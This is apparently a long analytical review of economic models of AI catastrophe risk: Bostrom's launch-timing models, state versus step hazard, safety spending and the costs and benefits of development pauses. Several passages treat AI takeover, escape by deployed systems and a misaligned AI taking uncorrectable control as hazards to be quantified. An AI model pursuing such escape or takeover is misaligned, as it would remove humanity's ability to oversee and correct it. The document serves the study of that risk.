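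The reply corrects a misreading of the 97%, but the objection does not depend on that number. The critics pointed out that it applies to the later models at whatever level of risk is optimal in them. In Bostrom's basic timing model, for example, if the initial risk is 50% and safety improves by 5% a year, the optimal time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also doubtful when people choose to launch a system they think has a one-in-three chance of killing everybody. Bostrom's point about inequality is stronger because it gives a reason to think the certain death of 97% is worse in one respect. Whether that outweighs the loss of all future generations depends on how much those generations count, and his framework gives them no weight.

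Jones's models contain the same equivalence, but they do count future births, so the rest of the criticism applies to them less directly.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of framework because it concentrates on the well-being of existing people and largely ignores what they want. Many of them care about humanity's future after their own deaths. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and finds that old people's wishes for their grandchildren and young people's wishes for their grandparents may roughly cancel out, but that calculation includes only people now alive. A person-affecting view could answer this objection by counting existing people's wishes for their descendants, and it would then tolerate less risk.

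Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring agreement from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. Häggström thinks that leaving the impersonal perspective for future work gives Bostrom a way to disown the policies his calculations favour. He also predicts that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, though he cites no survey.

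There is little evidence on how people actually value preventing extinction, and some of it suggests they value it less than Jones's method implies. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at spending on defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that American efforts since 2015 cost at most about $3 billion and lowered the chance of losing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark from Jones's method for the same period.

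Taken literally, this would mean that Americans think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier mentions that possibility, but also suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries also have an incentive to underspend because they can rely on others to deflect the asteroid. Her estimate assumes that each dollar bought the same reduction in risk, and she calls her figure for that reduction a guess. Public opinion does not suggest indifference either. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

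## Whether risk comes from time, from progress or from wealth

Most of the calculations so far assume that each year of running the AI adds the same hazard, whatever happens in that year. The danger might come from having powerful systems in the world, from building stronger ones, or from the size of the economy they run. The source determines whether slower development makes a catastrophe less likely, more likely or neither.

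### State hazard and step hazard

Gan uses the distinction between state and step hazards from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard accrues with time spent at a given level of technology. A deployed model might act against its developers' intentions on any day it is in use, so two years of use carry about twice the cumulative hazard of one. Step hazard, also called transition risk, accrues with each advance, however fast developers make it. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, whether the last model came out six months ago or six years ago.

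Let A be the level of technology and Ȧ its increase per year. If h(A) is the state hazard per year and k(A) the step hazard per unit of progress, the hazard rate is h(A) + k(A)·Ȧ. Crossing a small range of technology dA takes dA/Ȧ years, so the cumulative hazard can be added up over levels of technology instead of dates:

H = ∫ h(A)/Ȧ dA + ∫ k(A) dA.

Speed appears only in the first integral. Moving half as fast doubles the time spent at every level, which doubles the state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

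In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption 55-fold in 40 years with a cumulative hazard of 0.4. The next table shows the probability of catastrophe before consumption reaches the same level if it grows faster or slower.

| Growth rate | Time needed | All state hazard | Half of each at 10% growth | All step hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 20 years | 18% | 26% | 33% |
| 10% a year | 40 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |
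| 5% a year | 80 years | 55% | 45% | 33% |

Jones's stopping rule, v(c) = g/δ, works for either kind of hazard as long as the speed is fixed. With step hazard alone, changing the speed doesn't change g/δ, so the stopping point stays the same. With state hazard alone, faster AI raises g/δ, so the planner should let consumption rise further before stopping.

A pause on new models ends only the step hazard. To remove the state hazard as well, developers would have to withdraw the models already in use.

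### Why faster progress can lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state hazard alone. In the December 2024 version of their paper, the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Faster progress through any range of technology lowers X, even if it brings more dangerous technologies forward, because those technologies were coming anyway and people spend less time with each of them. But if X is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the long run. A temporary acceleration can't change that, although a permanent one might make X finite.

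Permanent stagnation is the worst case because it makes the hazard constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

The argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually, and this first model gives no reason to expect that. It also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard is a technology level multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of indefinite survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5,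 the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of indefinite survival is zero.

AI could resemble the counterexample if progress on capabilities speeds up but safety research does not. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that if transformative AI is near, several years of differential technological development, in which protective technologies are developed ahead of dangerous ones, could be quite valuable.

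### When a richer society buys more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives an economic reason for the hazard to fall. Technology level A would allow consumption of A, but the planner can choose to consume only a fraction x and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β how strongly restraint lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety could lower the hazard.

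At first people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later she starts to sacrifice consumption, up to the point where

u′(c)·c = β·δ·V.

The left side is the utility of a proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra hazard it brings, where V is the discounted value of the future. If the curvature γ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people get richer while V approaches an upper limit, so the hazard has to fall exponentially. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the left side is constant and V grows steadily, so the hazard falls only as 1/t. This is too slow to leave any chance of surviving indefinitely, because the sum of 1/t over all future time is infinite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level.

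Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1. High curvature, which made Jones's planner reluctant to run a risky AI, here makes the planner willing to pay for safety once she is rich. The hazard thus first rises and then falls as technology advances, a pattern called the "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar one in pollution.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years at roughly 0.16% a year, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%. About nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard then falls slowly, eventually by only 0.4% of its level each year. Gaining ten years' worth of progress all at once today would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points.

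A lasting acceleration also helps in this model because the prospect of a richer future raises V, which leads the planner to spend more on safety before the extra wealth arrives.

### When haste is dangerous in itself

Jones's model uses the simplest form of step hazard, in which each advance carries the same risk at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. Doubling the speed at every level of technology then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0, the risk halves, as with pure state hazard. If ζ is 1, the speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, the risk doubles, perhaps because researchers who run many experiments at once can't learn from one before starting the next.

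When ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, so it rises more than proportionally with speed. The December 2025 revision combines this convex hazard with state hazard. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary. The revision's abstract says this rate "may easily be high".

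To illustrate the trade-off, suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.2% a year, and new experiments add a hazard of 0.05% a year at normal speed, which rises with the square of the speed. The table gives the cumulative hazard for each advance that would take one year at normal speed.

| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.4% | 0.025% | 0.425% |
| Normal | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
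| Twice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Four times | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Eight times | 0.025% | 0.4% | 0.425% |

The safest speed, as a multiple of normal speed, is the square root of the ratio of existing technology's hazard to the hazard from new experiments, both measured at normal speed. Here that is twice normal speed. If existing technology carried a hazard of only 0.05% a year, normal speed would be safest, and if it carried none, slower would always be safer. So whether the world should speed up or slow down depends on how dangerous existing technology is compared with the next experiments.

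Safety spending makes acceleration less harmful in the 2024 model. Faster experiments lead the planner to tighten her precautions, so once she is paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). However, this relies on precautions whose cost does not rise with the number of experiments they cover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every laboratory at once. Safety equipment is different because each laboratory needs its own.

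### Objections to the hazard function

Nobody has measured α or β, and both could change as technology changes. If β were no larger than α, safety spending could not prevent an eventual catastrophe unless consumption fell to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the speed of growth would then make no difference to long-run survival, so only the case in which β is larger matters for the decision. That is a fair answer for someone who cares only about surviving forever, but most people would also care whether the catastrophe came in 50 years or 5,000.

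A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation may be better if the hazard is low today and the peak ahead is very high. 2PM concludes that zero growth is never the safe option once any danger exists, but this holds only over an unlimited horizon. Suppose today's hazard is 0.1% a year, and getting past the peak carries a 75% risk but leads to permanent safety. For almost 1,400 years, a world that stayed where it is would be more likely to still exist than one that took the risk. If flow utility stayed constant and the planner discounted at 2%, the hazard under stagnation would reduce expected welfare by less than 5%, so the planner would need an enormous gain in living standards to accept the 75% risk.

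This objection supports stopping before the peak. It supports slowing down only if people would use the extra time to lower the peak, because a slowdown alone would postpone the peak without avoiding it.

Another objection is that real policy is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. The objection is stronger for AI because the society in their model takes decades to become rich enough to change its priorities, while the takeoff in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months.

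### When the hazard rises with consumption

A richer society buys more safety only if people are still in charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers what happens after an AI has taken over key decisions with goals that nobody can correct. The AI raises consumption rapidly but neglects the side effects of growth, such as pollution, new weapons, and the loss of human purpose and agency. In the April 2026 revision, the hazard rate rises with consumption in one of two ways:

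δ = ε·ln c, or δ = δ_max·(1 − e^(−0.00005(c−1))).

The hazard has no upper limit under the first formula, the earlier example of a rising hazard. Under the second, it approaches a ceiling, δ_max. Consumption c is measured so that life at c = 1 has zero utility.

Although these are state hazards, faster growth now shortens humanity's expected lifespan. This does not contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, because faster growth lowers the risk of catastrophe before a given level of wealth is reached but raises the risk over a given number of years. In the first formula, with ε = 0.001 and consumption starting at 1, the risk of catastrophe before consumption has risen 55-fold is 2.6% if growth is 30% a year and 7.7% if it is 10%. After a century, the risk is 78% with the faster growth and 39% with the slower. Faster growth improves the chance of indefinite survival only if there is a safe level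 of technology to reach, and neither formula has one.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest hazard at which a planner would accept such an AI forever, rather than growth of 1.75% a year without it. The third column below gives this maximum hazard, assuming 30% growth with AI and a 3% discount rate.

| γ | Implied value of a life-year today, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable ceiling | Highest acceptable constant hazard if a life-year is worth 6 |
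|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 8.9% a year | 7.7% a year |
| 1 | 10.8 | 1.7% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.009% a year | 0.54% a year |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.00004% a year | 0.25% a year |

Much of their planner's intolerance of risk when γ is above 1 comes from how they measure consumption. Their published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. At γ = 2, this puts flow utility within 0.002% of its upper bound, so even infinite wealth would add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption. Jones estimates about 6 years of consumption, based on the choices people actually make about risk. The last column shows the limits recalculated with his figure for every γ. A higher γ still makes the planner more cautious, but at γ = 2 she accepts a hazard thousands of times higher than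 in the original.

Because of the same choice of units, the hazard in the second formula starts at about 90% of its ceiling. It behaves almost like the constant hazard of earlier sections, so the last column can use a constant rate for comparison.

With the logarithmic formula and the same growth and discount rates, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility accepts an ε of up to 0.00087. At that maximum, the hazard starts at about 0.9% a year and keeps rising, so humanity would last only about 50 years on average. For γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's assumptions imply that she would accept an ε of about 0.000004, or a starting hazard of around 0.004% a year. Their conclusion that she should never accept the AI is therefore slightly too strong.

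### Gan's equation for all three parts

Gan combines state hazard, step hazard and safety research in one equation:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

Here λ is the monthly hazard rate, written δ elsewhere. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. The state hazard h(F) is the monthly hazard from operating a model with capability F. Multiplying the speed of progress, Ḟ, by the step hazard per unit of capability gained, k(F), gives the step hazard per month.

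In this equation, S is the stock of safety knowledge, not the probability of survival. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both kinds of hazard. In the calibrated scenario, a month of safety research at the usual rate reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

Setting S to zero and removing the step hazard gives Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, in which speed lowers risk. With only the step hazard and no safety knowledge, speed doesn't matter, as in Jones's model. The new result is that speed raises risk when it leaves less time to learn before each new level of capability. This does not require ζ above 1 in Gan's equation, because the harm comes from missing knowledge, not from the rate of experimentation itself.

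At full speed, the scenario has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or a 75% risk, split equally between state and step hazard. If development took twice as long at every level but safety knowledge at each level stayed the same, the state half would double and the risk would rise to 87.5%. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. The pause itself adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the safety research done during it cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that 40%, which matches a judgment by the AI Futures Project, so the figure is not evidence that a pause would work this well.

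A pause helps if it reduces future hazard by more than the state hazard that accumulates while development waits, and this balance changes as capability rises. Just before the end of the full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month and almost no later hazard is left to reduce, so pausing then would be very dangerous. This conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when capability reaches 1.

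Even early on, safety learning favours delay only if there is a greater danger ahead to prepare for. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that slower research merely adds exposure if the state hazard is the same at every level of capability, there is no step hazard, and safety knowledge grows steadily with time. The hazard on any given date is then the same at either speed, but the slower path is exposed to it for longer.

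The factor e^(−S) rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that lessons from weak models protect equally well against strong ones, though Gan also considers cases in which early knowledge loses value. The second is that state and step hazard fall by the same proportion. Better monitoring of deployed models might lower the state hazard a lot, but developers might learn little from it about the next model they train.

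### A single decisive attempt

Some researchers expect most of the danger to come at a single point. Growiec and Prettner take up an argument by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) that people must align a transformative AI on the "first critical try", because a takeover would leave no chance to try again.

In Gan's terms, this is a step hazard concentrated at a single level of capability. If the attempt fails with probability p, k(F) has a spike there with a total area of −ln(1 − p). The chance of surviving everything is

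(1 − p)·e^(−H),

where H is the cumulative hazard from all other sources. With a 50% risk at the decisive attempt and a further cumulative hazard of 0.1, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.905, or 45%.

Developers may be able to lower p by reaching the threshold later and better prepared, but they can't lower it by crossing slowly. If Gan's factor applies to the spike, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces a 50% risk to 22%. If developers can learn little from weaker, controllable systems about one that could take over, the same year of research might barely reduce the risk. Much of the disagreement about delay is about which of these is true.

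A planner who checks only the current hazard rate gets no warning of the spike. Suppose she has run Jones's AI safely for ten years and consumption has grown 2.7-fold. She now faces a decisive attempt, followed by 10% growth forever with no further risk, while stopping now means no further growth. At a discount rate of 2%, she should accept a risk of up to 42% if utility is logarithmic but only 4.4% if γ is 2. This is the earlier lump-risk comparison, applied ten years into deployment instead of at the start.

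The argument against treating the risk as a single lump is that developers may face many smaller steps and learn from each. Dividing a 50% risk into ten equal steps leaves the total at 50% if nobody learns. If each success reduced the hazard of every remaining step by a fifth, the total would fall to 27%. Gradual progress therefore reduces the total risk only if failures are recoverable and developers get useful feedback between steps.

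### Evidence that could tell them apart

Each type of hazard fits some plausible route to catastrophe. State hazard fits a deployed system that has many opportunities to escape, or that criminals can misuse at any time. Step hazard fits dangerous properties that appear during training or soon after release. A gradual loss of control is better described by a hazard that rises with consumption, and a sudden takeover by a lump of risk. Real AI risk is probably a mixture, and the equal split in Gan's scenario is an assumption rather than an estimate.

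Records of serious incidents could help to estimate how much of the risk comes from time, from progress and from wealth. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the number of incidents per year if protective measures stay the same.

| Source of danger | Developers pause new models | Developers release models of the same kind twice as often | People use existing models twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
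| State hazard | incidents continue | little immediate change | more incidents if exposure depends on use |
| Step hazard, ζ = 1 | new incidents largely stop | twice as many per year, same number per release | little change |
| Step hazard, ζ above 1 | new incidents largely stop | more per release | little change |
| Hazard from consumption | incidents continue and increase if the economy grows | depends on the effect on growth | more incidents if output rises |

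Capability, the pace of releases and the scale of use have all risen together, so their effects are hard to separate in past data. A pause by one developer, or the continued use of an old model after its successor has come out, would give better evidence. Researchers would also have to allow for a delay between training and harm. A dangerous property acquired in training may not appear for months, which would make a step hazard look like a state hazard.

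A year without incidents at one level of capability is some evidence that the state hazard at that level is low. It is much weaker evidence about the step to the next level, and may be no evidence about a decisive attempt that nobody has yet made. To assess that risk, researchers need indirect tests, such as whether safety methods developed on weaker models work unchanged on stronger ones. Repeated success would support Gan's assumption that knowledge carries over. But nobody could test the last and most important transfer, to a system that could take control, until someone built that system.

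## Waiting or paying for a lower hazard

If much of the danger comes from launching one decisive system, the planner can try to make the launch safer first. She can wait while researchers work on the problem, or spend more money so that they solve more of it in the same time. Waiting leaves people exposed to every other danger, and spending on safety reduces what they can consume.

### When another year of waiting stops being worthwhile

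Binder (2021) wrote one of the simplest models of this choice, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Binder's planner cares only about the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch then succeeds. If the background hazard is m a year and a launch at date t would succeed with probability A(t), that chance is

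e^(−mt) · A(t).

Waiting raises the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch, A′/A, is greater than the yearly background hazard, m. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and another year of research would lower it to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, so waiting is worthwhile only if the background hazard is below 2.5% a year.

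If research lowers the launch risk at a steady rate k, and the background hazard is m, the planner should launch when the risk reaches m/(m + k). This threshold depends heavily on what counts as background hazard. For people alive today, it is their own mortality, about 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average, while for humanity as a whole it is the risk of extinction from other causes, which may be nearer 0.1% a year. The table assumes a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year.

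| Background hazard | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (individual deaths) | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| 0.1% a year (extinction) | 1% | 39 years | 95% |

Each planner's date is a poor choice by the other's standard. After a 39-year wait, a person with a 2.5% yearly risk of death would have only a 37% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50% from launching immediately. Launching after nine years would give humanity a 79% chance of success instead of 95%. The two dates are further apart if research is slow. At k = 1% a year, the planner who counts individual deaths launches immediately, while the one who counts only extinction waits 170 years.

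Binder's model also implies that a planner who faces any lasting background hazard should eventually launch the system, however dangerous it is, because humanity would otherwise certainly die out from something else.

Binder also concludes that publishing a safety technique could tempt a government or company that fears for its own survival to launch while the risk is still far too high for everyone else. Such an actor faces a higher background hazard than humanity does, so it will accept a higher launch risk. But if the technique cuts the launch risk from 25% to 15%, and the actor's threshold is 20%, the actor launches now at 15% instead of about two years later at 20%. Publication makes things worse only on the extra assumption that something would have stopped the actor during those two years.

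### How long people alive today would wait

Bostrom's basic timing model resembles the first row of the table. It keeps the mortality rates of his launch-or-never model, m₀ = 1/40 a year before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, but also counts the years people live before the launch. In Bostrom's appendix, the planner launches when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

When m₁ is zero, this is Binder's rule. If the launch risk starts at 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year, the planner waits 9.4 years and launches at a risk of 19%.

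Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. At an initial risk of 50%, if research removes less than about 2.3% of the risk a year, waiting loses more years of life than it saves, so the planner launches immediately. The planner waits longest, 9.6 years, when research removes about 8% of the risk a year. If research removes half the risk every year, the planner waits only 3.9 years, because by then the risk is down to 3.4% and there is little to gain from waiting longer.

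Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, a life after launch that is twice as good, and the mild curvature of 0.26 mentioned earlier, which is in line with estimates from health economics. Each column below keeps the changes from the columns before it, and the initial risk is 50%.

| Risk removed per year | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Curvature of 0.26 | Risk at launch in the last case |
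|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | 142 years | launch now | 1.9 years | 49.9% |
| 1% | launch now | 29 years | launch now | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the gain from launching. At 3%, the longer life is worth only 1.8 times as much as the present one, instead of 35 times, so people have less reason to risk the lives they already have. The 142-year wait in the first row in effect means never launching, since about 97% of the people whose interests the model counts would have died by then.

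The planner launches sooner if life after launch would be better, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, she would still wait 3.6 years at 10% progress, because a failed launch would forfeit it. When the main benefit of launching is a much better life, discounting leads her to launch earlier, not later as before, because an impatient planner wants that life sooner.

Bostrom concludes that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress falls within an intermediate range. His tables support this, but they also show that the best wait depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. If research removes half the risk each year, none of the other assumptions changes the wait by more than about eight months. If it removes 1% a year, the wait ranges from zero to 29 years depending on those assumptions. At 10% a year,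 the planner launches with a risk of between 15% and 25% in every column.

The result also changes a lot if existing people care even slightly about posterity. One critic of the paper suggested assuming that they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the undiscounted model with 10% progress, they would then accept a wait of almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the launch risk from 19% to about 6%.

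Existing people would also disagree about how long to wait. In the same model, someone with ten years left to live would wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left would wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the opposing view that life beyond about 70 adds little, which would favour the young and a later launch, but rejects it because it may only reflect the poor health that now comes with old age.

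### A short pause once AGI exists

So far we have assumed that research removes the same share of the risk every year. Bostrom finds this unrealistic, because researchers cannot study a system that nobody has built. His multiphase model separates the years before AGI is available, when safety progress is moderate, from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. During the pause, researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, so progress is very fast at first. It then slows as they run out of easy problems.

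One of his scenarios assumes that AGI is available now. The last column shows what happens to an initial risk of 50%.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow progress | unlimited | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

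With the 3% discount rate and the other adjustments, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. If AGI is ten years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, the best pause is never longer than 1.3 years.

These durations mostly reflect the assumed lengths of the stages. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end when the first, second and third stages do, because the planner usually stops waiting when the assumed rate of progress drops. The model therefore gives a good reason to pause while safety work on the finished system is going unusually well, but the advice to pause for months rather than decades follows from Bostrom's guess about how long that will last. With an initial risk of 50%, the recommended pause still ends in a launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone.

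Bostrom also lets the planner shorten the years before AGI. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and AGI would normally take five years, during which research removes 5% of the risk each year. The planner would rather have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This brings the launch forward by five years and raises the risk to 26%, compared with 20% if the planner kept to the normal schedule and paused for the same length of time. The risk rises so little because hurrying only forfeits the safety research of the skipped years. The case for hurrying would be weaker if rushed development also made the system more dangerous or left researchers less able to use the pause.

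The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. Systems close to AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the risk of war. If mortality doubled once AGI became available, the pause at an initial risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 to 2.6 years. If medicine instead lowered mortality to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the same pause would grow to 18 years, or 34 years at a discount rate of 1.5%.

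Even the prospect of such medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then expose them to about as much risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. Critics of the paper reply that this possibility should be central to it, since a narrower AI or ordinary research might extend lives without a dangerous launch. Bostrom shows how the answer would change but does not estimate how likely the breakthrough is, so his main tables probably understate the value of waiting.

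### How a pause can backfire

In all these models, the planner can choose a date and keep to it. In reality nobody has such control, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

A pause could go wrong in ways that make the time less useful for safety. Badly designed rules might produce paperwork instead of research. Development might continue in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military programmes exempt from the pause. Computing hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends, before society has had a chance to adapt to weaker systems.

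The wait itself could also do harm. People would be exposed for longer to existing AI and to dangers that better AI could reduce. Countries might accuse one another of cheating, and a campaign stressing AI's strategic value could intensify the race. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control that moves the world towards totalitarianism. A recession could make politics more hostile.

The campaign could also fail politically. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If people ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, those who gave them would lose credibility. Activists might become violent, and AI companies might work together to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whoever is in charge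 might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades.

Critics in the online discussion of the paper say much of this list consists of straw men. They accept that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but think one in 2026 probably would not be. They argue that cheating and relocation show only that a pause may fail, not that acceleration would be safer. They also find the recession argument weak, because the world economy prospered before advanced AI existed.

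The critics are right that a pause can be ineffective without being harmful, but whether it does harm depends on whose welfare counts. Existing people have a 12% chance of dying during a five-year pause. If a launch now has a 50% chance of success, the pause must raise that to about 57% to leave them no worse off. A planner who counts only extinction, at a risk of 0.1% a year, needs a rise of only a quarter of a percentage point. Paperwork and wasted time are therefore serious objections from Bostrom's perspective, which counts the deaths of existing people, but minor ones for this planner. A jump in AI capabilities or a shift to reckless developers would be a concern from both perspectives, because it could make the eventual launch more dangerous than one today.

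Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and permanence. An international ban could close the military loophole, but tight enforcement would stop AI development everywhere, making permanent abandonment more likely. He sees some room for a limited agreement, such as one between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

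### Pausing before a long deployment

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, waiting lowers a one-off risk at launch. Houlden instead considers a pause that lowers the yearly hazard of the deployment that follows. The lower hazard also lets the planner run the AI for longer before the risk outweighs the growth. The downside of waiting in this model is delayed economic growth rather than a delayed cure for ageing.

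Houlden first tests a six-month pause, assuming growth of 30% a year with AI and 2% a year during the pause and after the shutdown. The pause lowers the hazard from 1% a year to either 0.95% or 0.9%. Houlden reports that it raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of all discounted future welfare. In the other cases the pause reduces welfare, by around 0.4% at worst.

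The losses at higher curvature are hard to reproduce. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 4%, AI raises total welfare by only 2.6%, so postponing it by six months lowers welfare by about 0.1%. The best run lasts about three and a half years. Lowering the hazard from 1% to 0.9% a year over that time raises the chance of survival by about 0.35 percentage points, so the pause should bring a net welfare gain of about 0.2%.

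Houlden next lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, only planners with low curvature or a low discount rate paused, and only if the hazard fell quickly. One optimal pause lasted 5 years and lowered the hazard to 0.6% a year, and another lasted 13 years and lowered it to 0.27%. Houlden reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected these results, and the corrected code gives non-zero pauses in more cases. The post still shows the old table, so readers who skip the note at the top will get too negative a view of pausing.

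Solving the same problem with the formulas from earlier sections supports the correction. The next table uses a 4% discount rate and a hazard that falls at 10% a year during the pause.

| γ | Best run without a pause | Total risk | Best pause | Hazard afterwards | Best run afterwards | Total risk | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 years | 51% | 7 years | 0.50% a year | about 165 years | 56% | 4.8% |
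| 2 | 3.4 years | 3.3% | 5.4 years | 0.58% a year | 4.8 years | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.3 years | 1.3% | 3.6 years | 0.70% a year | 1.7 years | 1.2% | 0.04% |

All three planners pause for several years. With γ = 2 or 3, they gain so little that a modest political or economic loss would cancel the benefit. With logarithmic utility the gain is large, but the total risk of extinction rises from 51% to 56%, because the pause halves the hazard and the planner responds by running the AI more than twice as long. Someone who supports a pause to make extinction less likely would also have to limit the deployment.

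Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally and points out that a pause does not make AI safer unless someone does the research. A fuller model would let the planner choose how much to spend on that research.

### Spending on safety

Jones starts his 2025 paper on safety spending by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger comes over the next two decades, that sum is equivalent to about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years.

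This calculation gives the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, each person has about 120 years of consumption at stake, and giving up 1% of consumption for the ten years before the danger adds up to a tenth of a year's consumption. This is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.08 percentage points, or a twelfth of a 1% risk.

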